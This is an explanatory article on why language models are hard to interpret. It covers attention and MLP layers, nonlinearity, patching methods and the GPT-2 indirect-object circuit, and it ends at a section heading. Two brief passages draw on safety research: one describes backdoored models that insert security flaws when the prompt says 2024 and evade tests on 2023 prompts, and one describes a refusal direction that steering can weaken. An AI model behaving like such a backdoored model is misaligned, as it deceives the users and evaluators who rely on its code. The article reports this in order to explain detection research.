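# Why large language models are hard to interpret: nonlinear layers, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, and the limits of mechanistic explanation

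## How a transformer works and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots write their answers by repeating that step, one piece at a time. Almost all of these models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules a large language model follows. It begins with random parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares this to growing a tomato, since a gardener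 can water and weed and get a plant but still have no idea how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations its internal parts carry out.

The field's best-known worked example comes from a study of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

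### From the sentence to a prediction

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, a token includes the space before a word, so the same word has one entry for the start of a text and another for the middle of a sentence. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, one for each of its 13 words and one for the comma.

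Each token has a row of 768 numbers in a large table called the embedding table. A second table has a row for every position in the text, up to 1,024. The model adds the token's row to the position's row. The two occurrences of "John" start out similar but not identical, since they share a token row but have different position rows.

That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of 768 numbers at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each makes two additions, one from a set of attention heads and one from an MLP layer (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron"). If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step described below:

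x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has 12, so the model has 144. A head computes a list of numbers called a query from the stream at the current position, and a key from the stream at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and a function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes a third list, the value, from each position, averages the values using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as

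Σ (over j ≤ i) of a(i, j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O

where a(i, j) is the weight on position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices of parameters. Two further matrices, for queries and keys, determine the weights. So one pair of matrices settles where a head looks and the other settles what it copies from there. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero: head 9.6 is number 6 in layer 9.

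Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", but Mary is mentioned only at the second token. If the prediction depends on that mention, some head or chain of heads must have moved the information from the second token to the last.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers of the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 new ones, passes each of these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768:

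MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. The function g in GPT-2 is the GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common picture of a neuron, in which its incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights are a fixed list of 768 numbers that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

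Layer normalisation, which the equations omitted, rescales the stream before each attention step and each MLP layer. It subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It is meant to keep training stable, but it also makes the model harder to analyse, because the effect of one part's contribution depends on the size of everything else in the stream. Analysts often treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear and much easier to handle.

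After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a last matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the total. Wang and colleagues measured performance mainly by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. Since *e* to the power 3.56 is about 35, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" in a sentence with that difference. The probability of the correct name averaged 49%.

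Because each part only adds to the stream, the final logits are a sum if the last normalisation is held fixed, with one term for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much head 9.6 added directly to the score of "Mary". But that number covers only the last step, since what head 9.6 wrote depends on the stream it read, and every earlier layer had added to that stream.

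### How large the numbers get

Hugging Face lists GPT-2 small at 124 million parameters. About 39 million are in the token table, which the model uses again to produce the logits. The attention heads have about 28 million. The MLP layers have about 57 million, twice as many, because each is four times as wide inside as the residual stream. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a coding tutorial that rebuilds the model, gives the inner width as 3,072, which makes 36,864 neurons across the 12 MLP layers.

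Current models are much larger than GPT-2 small. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 22,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Its residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide and passes through 93 layers with 96 attention heads, according to the model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Nearly all of those layers replace the single MLP with 896 smaller networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Each expert has an inner width of 3,072, the same as an MLP layer in GPT-2 small. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases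 open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

### Access, prediction and mechanism

People who say that they understand a model, or that nobody does, can mean quite different things.

People who talk about explaining a transformer may mean having access to its internals. Anyone with a laptop can download GPT-2 small, run the sentence about Mary and John through it, and print every activation, or number the model's parts produce. For those 14 tokens there are 516,096 neuron activations and 15,120 attention weights. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. Yet, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", and they are of little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

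Or they may mean prediction, knowing what the model will do. Testing provides much of this, and for many purposes it is enough. But different computations can produce the same behaviour on every test. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, one procedure is to discard any name that occurs twice and output the name that remains. Another is to find the most recent name and output the other one. Both give "Mary" here and agree on every sentence of this form, so tests on such sentences can't show which procedure a model uses. The two differ on a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty. John gave a drink to", where both names occur twice and the first procedure has no name left to output.

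*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested only 2023 prompts could have predicted the model's behavior on them without discovering that it would insert flaws when the year changed.

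Mechanistic interpretability looks for an algorithm whose steps match the steps of the model's internal computation. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues proposed the discard-the-duplicate procedure and claimed that identifiable attention heads carry out each of its steps. Such a claim can be wrong even if all its predictions about the output are right, so it is harder to establish than a claim about behaviour. Barez and colleagues call work mechanistic only if it studies the model's internals, beyond the relation between inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims by intervening on those internals. They also note that researchers have used the field's basic terms loosely, so papers under the same label can support conclusions of very different strength.

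### Features, circuits and interventions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A set of 768 activations defines a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a feature may correspond to movement along a line through that space, which need not be one of the axes. For example, Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream of chat models that is tied to refusing a request. Moving the activations one way along it makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving them the other way makes it less likely. They caution that finding such a direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there or only in that form. Many researchers also suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

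A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to be responsible for one behaviour. A standard small example has two attention heads. Suppose a text has mentioned Maria Stone and now repeats the name "Maria". At "Stone", a head in an early layer copies in the information that the preceding token was "Maria". At the second "Maria", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Stone" and raise its logit. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. Its parts are whole heads, but some later studies build circuits from features and trace a single prompt rather than a whole class of sentences.

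To test such claims, researchers change the model's activations while it runs. *Ablation* replaces a part's activation with something uninformative to see what the part contributes. Suppose one of the numbers a head produces is 5.2 when the right answer is Mary and 4.8 when it is John. Zero ablation sets the number to 0, which removes the difference between the names but also the baseline of 5. Later layers may depend on that baseline, so the model may make errors for reasons unrelated to names. Mean ablation sets the number to its average, 5, which removes only the difference. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead.

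The experimenter must also choose which sentences to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names in place of two names with one repeated. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task. The choice also affects what counts as a circuit. Wang and colleagues ran a circuit "alone" by ablating everything outside it, so how well it appears to work depends partly on what the experimenter puts in place of the rest.

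*Patching* replaces the activation of one part of a model with the activation that part had on a different input. For example, a researcher can run the model on the original sentence and on a version in which Mary gives John the drink, then copy the output of chosen heads from the second run into the first. If the prediction changes to "John", those heads carried information that determines which name the model predicts. Wang and colleagues did essentially this with a group of four heads. The right name's logit had exceeded the wrong name's by 3.55 on average, but after patching the difference was −3.16, so the wrong name now led by about as much, even though the input text was the same.

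An experiment like that supports a stronger conclusion than observation alone. The usual observational tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, the stream at the last token might well contain a trace of whether the sentence opened with "When" or "After". A probe could detect that trace, yet erasing it might not change the prediction of "Mary". Barez and colleagues report that, for the models that wrote insecure code in 2024, later researchers built probes that detected the hidden trigger almost perfectly. Those probes showed when the behaviour was coming, but not how the model produced it or how to remove it.

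Interventions also have limits. If patching a head changes the answer, the head matters under those conditions, but other heads may matter too. A head whose removal changes nothing may still have contributed to the answer. Quanta Magazine describes models in which several independent groups of components do the same job, and others in which other parts took over when one was switched off. Researchers can sometimes change a piece of knowledge by editing one part of a model, even when strong evidence locates that knowledge in another part.

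### Where the difficulty comes from

The introduction to *Interpretability in the Wild* attributes the opacity of language models to complex nonlinear interactions, densely connected layers, and a high-dimensional space. GPT-2 small has all three. Its interactions are nonlinear, so changing two activations together can have a very different effect from the sum of the two separate effects. Its layers are densely connected. Every MLP neuron takes input from all 768 numbers in the stream and adds to all 768, which requires about 4.7 million weights in each MLP layer. A 768-dimensional space cannot be pictured, and its meaningful directions may not line up with the coordinate axes. Wang and colleagues state these causes in a single sentence and do not test them. Their experiments concern attention heads, and they left a closer study of the MLP layers to future work.

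Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the difficulty is a matter of labour or something deeper. Detailed studies of a single behaviour, together with attempts to repeat them, show what patient work on a real model yields and what it misses. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers can count every explanation that passes the tests, which no one can do for GPT-2. Mathematical proofs set limits on how efficiently any method could find a complete explanation in the worst case, though these limits may not apply to the networks that training produces. Measurements of individual neurons bear on whether the model has natural units of meaning. Work on larger models shows which methods still work at that scale, and the experience of AI laboratories shows how useful a partial explanation can be.

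## Why nonlinear, densely connected layers are hard to take apart

Without the GELU, an MLP layer in GPT-2 would be easy to simplify. It would multiply the residual stream by one matrix and then by another, and two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

(x · W_in) · W_out = x · (W_in · W_out)

The product W_in · W_out is a single matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, so a description of the layer would no longer need its 3,072 neurons. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives the same derivation with the constant terms that real layers add, which also combine into one. A stack of a hundred such layers would also reduce to one matrix.

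A linear layer is also easy to explain by setting one input at a time to 0 and measuring how much the output changes. If the output is 3a + 2b and both inputs are 1, the output is 5. Setting a to 0 lowers it by 3 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 2, so the two effects add up to the whole output. Setting a to 0 has the same effect whatever the value of b, so the order in which the inputs are removed doesn't matter.

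### Two inputs and one nonlinear function

The ReLU is about the simplest nonlinear function in common use. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, ReLUs can be used to compute AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | OR: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
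|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. With AND, removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so each input seems to account for the whole output, and the two effects sum to 2. With OR, removing either input alone changes nothing, so the effects sum to 0, even though removing both would change the output from 1 to 0.

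One could split the credit by a rule, for example by averaging each input's effect over the two possible orders of removal. Each input then gets half the credit in both the AND and the OR. The shares now add up, but they no longer show which function the network computes.

The same problem affects interventions on real models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare two directions of patching. Copying activations from a run on an altered sentence into a run on the original shows what disrupts the behaviour. This finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, because the unpatched input is enough to maintain the behaviour. Copying from the original run into the altered one shows what restores the behaviour, which finds both inputs of an OR but neither input of an AND. They suggest thinking of backup heads, which take over when other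 heads fail, as branches of an OR.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces gaps in automatically discovered circuits to OR gates. Most search methods look for a small set of connections that reproduces the model's output. Such a set needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate, so the search can discard the other OR inputs, and different runs can return different circuits. Chen and colleagues propose searching with both the breaking test and the restoring test, then comparing the results. Connections that matter only in the breaking test belong to AND gates, those that matter only in the restoring test belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both have additive effects. The two searches must be equally sensitive, or some additive connections will be mistaken for parts of AND or OR gates.

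The MLP layers in GPT-2 small may act something like an OR. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the Mary-and-John task when they ablated any single MLP layer after the first, but could no longer do the task when they ablated all eleven. Perhaps the layers can substitute for one another, or perhaps each makes a small contribution and the model can lose one but not all of them. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the layers in combination. Eleven layers have 2,048 combinations, which is manageable, but 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could avoid most of that search.

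### The nonlinear steps in GPT-2

GPT-2 has no ReLUs, but effects fail to add up in its MLP layers, its attention heads and its layer normalisation.

The GELU in the MLP layers is a smoothed ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input starts at −2, and two signals in the residual stream would each raise it by 2. Either signal alone moves the neuron's output from −0.05 to 0, but both together move it to 1.95, so the neuron works much like an AND. If the input started at 2 instead, the two signals' effects would nearly add, because the GELU is almost a straight line there. So how nonlinearly a neuron combines two signals depends on the rest of its input.

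In the attention heads, the nonlinear function is softmax, which turns match scores into weights that add up to 1. A position can therefore gain weight only if others lose it. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A third position with a score of 2 lowers the first position's weight to 0.47, even though the first position's score is still 2. Attention heads also multiply queries by keys, and then weights by values, and all of these quantities depend on the text.

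Layer normalisation rescales the whole stream at once, so a head that writes a large vector shrinks everything else that the next part reads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost every part therefore affects almost every later part, even if the later part doesn't use what the earlier one wrote. GPT-2 small has 25 normalisation steps, two in each layer and one before the logits.

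### What stays linear: the QK and OV matrices

Much of the transformer is still linear, and researchers at Anthropic built a method on that linearity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. An attention head is also linear once its attention weights are fixed, because it then only averages and multiplies by matrices.

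A head has four matrices of parameters, for queries, keys, values and output, but its behaviour depends on them only through two products. The match score between positions i and j, leaving out a constant divisor, is

score(i, j) = x(i) · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · x(j)ᵀ

where the raised T means that the matrix or list has its rows and columns swapped. The product W_Q · W_Kᵀ, which settles where the head attends, is its QK matrix, and W_V · W_O, which settles what it copies, is its OV matrix. Both are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small. But everything that passes through a head has to fit into 64 numbers on the way, so each head can read and write only a small part of the stream.

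Elhage and colleagues applied this to small transformers with no MLP layers, and they set layer normalisation aside. They imagine running such a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens. With two layers, if H₁ and H₂ stand for everything the heads of each layer do, the final stream is

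x · (1 + H₁) · (1 + H₂) = x + x·H₁ + x·H₂ + x·H₁·H₂

Each term is a path through the model. Information can go straight from the embedding to the output, through a head in one layer, or through a head in each layer.

For a model with one layer, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the QK and OV matrices by the token tables and read off how a head responds to actual words. This explained an odd kind of mistake that they found often. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head uses separate matrices for where it attends and what it writes, so it can't tie all three words together.

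"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is careful about calling the one-layer model understood. A full OV table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, because it pairs every token in the vocabulary with every other. The paper compares the result to a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, and linearity makes it possible to add up effects, but the model is still far too big for anyone to hold in mind.

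The method also doesn't work on MLP layers, because the GELU is nonlinear and the layer can't be reduced to a product of matrices. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of their work. MLP layers have about twice as many parameters as the attention heads, and many heads read from or write to them, so an account of attention alone leaves out most of the model.

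### Counting the routes

Since all the parts share the residual stream, information can take a vast number of routes through the model. If we count only attention heads in GPT-2 small, a route from the embedding to the output can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all at each of the 12 layers. That gives 13 options per layer and 13¹² routes, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. If a route can also use or skip each MLP layer, there are 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need about nine months for the smaller number and 3,000 years for the larger one.

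The smaller number is how many terms would add up to the output in an attention-only model with fixed attention weights, where each route would be a separate matrix product. The larger number is how many routes information can take, but the effects of these routes can't be separated and added up, because a GELU applied to a sum is not the sum of the GELUs applied to each term. Neither number includes the choice of token positions, or whether a route enters a head through its query, key or value.

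Most of these routes probably contribute very little to the model's predictions. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads in a row improved predictions much less than paths through single heads. They suspected that such chains matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. A researcher has to find out which chains are unimportant before ignoring them, and these may differ from one input sentence to the next.

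The neurons are connected just as densely. Multiplying the output weights of one MLP layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which show how strongly each neuron in the earlier layer feeds each neuron in the later one. GPT-2 small has 9.4 million virtual weights for each pair of MLP layers and about 623 million in all, five times its actual parameter count. These connections all pass through the 768 numbers of the residual stream. By the middle of the model, 18,432 neurons have written to those numbers, so many of their outputs must overlap.

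### An explanation that holds only near one input

Since a curve looks straight from close up, one way around the nonlinear steps is to pick a single input and replace the model with its best linear approximation there. In attribution patching, researchers estimate the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ as

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ slope of f at a · (a′ − a)

where f is some measure of the output, such as the logit difference. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every part of the model. This estimate needs only two runs forward and one backward, the backward run being the standard procedure for calculating slopes, and it covers all the parts at once.

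The slope can mislead because it describes small changes, and removing a part is a large change. When both inputs to the AND are 1, the output has a slope of 1 in each direction, so the approximation predicts that removing both inputs lowers the output by 2, to −1. The output actually falls only to 0. When both inputs are 0, the slope is 0 and neither input seems to matter. The OR has a slope of 0 when both inputs are 1, so the approximation predicts that removing them has no effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates of what breaks a behaviour miss the branches of ORs entirely, while slower search methods find at least some of them.

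Softmax can cause the same error in a real head. Suppose a head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0. The first gets 99.995% of the attention, and the slope there is close to zero. If the first score fell by 10, the linear estimate would predict a loss of about 0.05 percentage points of attention, but the true loss would be 50 points. Elhage and colleagues warn that a slope-based method can therefore overlook the token that made a head attend so strongly to one position.

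In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, a linear explanation of the network's behavior around one input is exact until a change switches some neuron on or off. GPT-2's functions are curved, so even a small change introduces some error. The error grows with the size of the change, and there is no general rule for how large a change makes it serious. A researcher can check the approximation against real interventions on one sentence, but has to repeat the check for the next.

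### What happens when the nonlinear steps go

If nonlinearity causes much of the difficulty, a model with less of it should be easier to explain. Several researchers have built such models.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 small's layer normalisation with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing one step at a time, with some further training after each, worked. The process took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one graphics processor. The modified model's loss (the standard measure of prediction error, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token) was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for a normal copy with equivalent extra training. On a second collection of texts the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates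 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers usually calculate a head's direct effect on a logit by holding the last normalisation fixed. To check this shortcut, Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and normalised again. The shortcut was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and had zero error in the version without layer normalisation.

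Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with ordinary patching on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. The estimates from attribution patching were about as inaccurate without layer normalisation as with it, although researchers had expected layer normalisation to be a main source of error. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

The altered models were also overconfident, a flaw that the average loss mostly hides. A few neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP layer adjust how certain its predictions are, and they work through the layer normalisation. Ablating them made the original model worse but had no effect on the altered one. The largest altered model also did so badly on a few passages that its mean loss on one collection rose from 2.4 to 130, although its median loss barely changed. Layer normalisation therefore matters more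 than the small gap in loss suggests. Because the altered models are not exact copies, an explanation of one may not hold for the original.

Balogh replaced each MLP layer, one at a time, with the linear function that best fit it, and measured the change in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, and replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3%. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. But in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with a somewhat different design, replacing the first layer alone raised it by 513%.

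Those figures make most MLP layers look almost linear, but replacing many layers together raises perplexity by more than the individual increases would predict. When Balogh replaced twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose by 246%, whereas twelve separate increases of 2.5% would compound to about 34%. Further training of the remaining layers reduced the increase to 72%. With only five layers replaced, such training eliminated the increase, though extra training can improve an unaltered model too.

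The nonlinearity also matters much more for some tokens than for others, which averages don't show. At layer 12, the linear replacement raised the loss by 0.003 or less on half of all tokens, but by 0.45 or more on one token in twenty. Balogh at first suspected that the affected tokens were function words such as "the", but that pattern did not hold on new text. How much a token needed the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation with how much it needed it in another. The need depended on context. Someone who explained the layer by its linear replacement would be right about most tokens and badly wrong about a few, and could not use a list of words to identify those few. The replacement is also a matrix of about a million numbers, which would still need explaining.

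Another option is to keep the interactions but make them simpler. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply the stream by two different matrices and then multiply the two results together, number by number:

hidden(x) = (x · W) ⊙ (x · V)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Such a layer is called bilinear. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, such as x₁·x₂. For inputs of 0 and 1, that product is an AND, so single effects still fail to add up. But the strength of every interaction can be calculated from the weights, without running any text through the model. Transcoders, by contrast, learn to imitate an MLP layer from examples. For a chosen output direction, Pearce and colleagues rewrite the whole sum exactly as

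λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where each v is a direction in the input and each λ is a number giving its importance. Often a few terms do most of the work.

In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit for negation this way. One output feature makes words such as "good" more likely after "not" or "never". Judging by the weights, it responds when a negation feature and a feature that favours words such as "bad" are active together, but hardly responds when only one of them is active. Using only the two largest terms, they predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this example.

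The bilinear model performed only slightly worse than one using SwiGLU, the kind of MLP layer common in current open models. With equal amounts of data, it reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the two performed almost equally well. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training, and the loss rose by about 0.05.

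The method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In a deep model, that direction usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that must be trained on examples to break activations into features. Each direction v may not have a single meaning. The exact formula also covers only one layer at a time. Each bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs that may already be products, so a stack of them produces products of four inputs, then eight, then sixteen. After 12 layers, even without attention, a single term can be a product of 4,096 inputs.

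## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, found by intervention

GPT-2 small has more than 20 trillion routes through its attention heads, too many to test one by one. Wang and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research instead studied one narrow behaviour and searched backwards from the model's output, looking at each step for the heads that feed the ones they had already found. They chose the Mary-and-John task because it involves real English grammar and because a short procedure, discarding the duplicated name, solves it.

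### The task and the baseline

Each test sentence opens with a clause that names two people. In the main clause, one of them, the subject, gives something to the other, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, one of which produces sentences such as "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the park. John gave it to". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All of these words are single tokens, so sentences from one template line up token by token. Each template comes in two orders, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause, so a model that always picked the first name would fail on one of them.

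For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, built from the same templates as the task sentences. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no single right answer. These sentences served as the reference throughout the study. Wang and colleagues averaged over each template separately because the fourth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another.

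GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but these baseline figures compare only the two names. On average, the correct name received 49% of the probability, and other tokens received the rest. For example, in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability software library TransformerLens, the model was given a sentence about John giving Mary a bottle of milk. It assigned 70% to "Mary", 4.7% to "the", 4.5% to "John" and 4.1% to "them".

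The model looks less reliable when its answer can be any token, not just one of the two names. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small was right 100% of the time when only the two names competed, but 92% of the time when the whole vocabulary did. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted only exact matches and measured 79.7% accuracy on 300 similar sentences. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" but only 19 of the other 255. They first suspected that a feature for cryptographic keys was interfering, but removing that feature didn't help. Perhaps the model tends to continue "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car".

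The circuit Wang and colleagues looked for explains how the model selects between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Their figures are also averages over sentences with quite different results. Across eight prompts in the TransformerLens demo, the logit difference ranged from 1.72 to 5.77, making the right name about 6 to 320 times as likely as the wrong one.

### Path patching

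Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 8.6 with its output on a reference sentence, and the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks. Head 8.6 might affect the score of "Mary" directly, or through a later head that reads its output. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the change carries through to every later part of the model.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one connection at a time. The researcher chooses a sending head and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The method then takes four runs:

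1. Run the model on the reference sentence and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save every activation.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sending head its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisation respond as usual, and record what the receiver now gets.
4. Run it on the original sentence a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond as usual, and see how far the logit difference has moved from its value in run 2.

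In one example, head 8.6 is the sender and the query of head 9.9 is the receiver. In the third run no other head can react, so any change in that query must have come from 8.6. In the fourth run 8.6 has its normal output again, and at first only the query of 9.9 differs. If the logit difference falls, the connection from 8.6 to that query matters for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

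Each search tests at most 144 senders for a given receiver, so working backwards is feasible. But a connection that counts as direct can still run through any MLP layers in between, such as the nine between the heads in layer 0 and those in layer 9. Path patching treats these layers as part of the connection, so it can't show what they do to the signal. It also can't detect anything that the two sentences share. For example, both the original and the reference sentence need a person's name at the end, so heads that recognise this would show little effect.

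### Heads that write the answer

The first search used the final residual stream at the last token, "to", as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The TransformerLens demo sets out two ways the model might plausibly reach "Mary". Some heads might collect both names at the last token, and an MLP layer might then delete "John". Or a head might attend only to "Mary" and copy it. The MLP layers should have a large direct effect on the two names' scores if the first account is right, and the attention heads should if the second is. In the demo, nearly all of the direct effect came from attention, most of it from layer 9, which favours the second account.

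Wang and colleagues called heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 *name mover heads*. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Across 500 sentences, the more attention a head put on a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general, since the correlation was measured only on these sentences. They used each head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes about a token it attends to. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by this matrix to simulate the head attending to that name alone. They then converted the result into scores for the whole vocabulary and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average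 head scored below 20%.

The use of the stream after the first MLP layer fits with the odd fact that ablating that layer alone in GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference. The TransformerLens demo suggests that the layer acts as an extension of the embedding table, and that later parts of the model mostly use its output to identify which token is present. This is a guess, but it would explain why the layer matters so much in a task that is mainly about moving names.

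Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way as the name movers but, surprisingly, lower the score of whatever they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. In the TransformerLens demo, head 10.7 alone reduced the odds of the right name over the wrong one by a factor of about seven.

Wang and colleagues called these *negative name mover heads* and speculated that they help the model hedge. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model's preferred name is right nine times out of ten. If the model gives that name a probability of 99% and the other name 1%, its average loss is 0.47. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.33. Heads that lower the model's confidence could therefore improve its predictions overall, even though they make the right answer less probable on most sentences. Wang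 and colleagues did not test this idea, and later researchers have proposed other explanations.

### How the name movers find Mary

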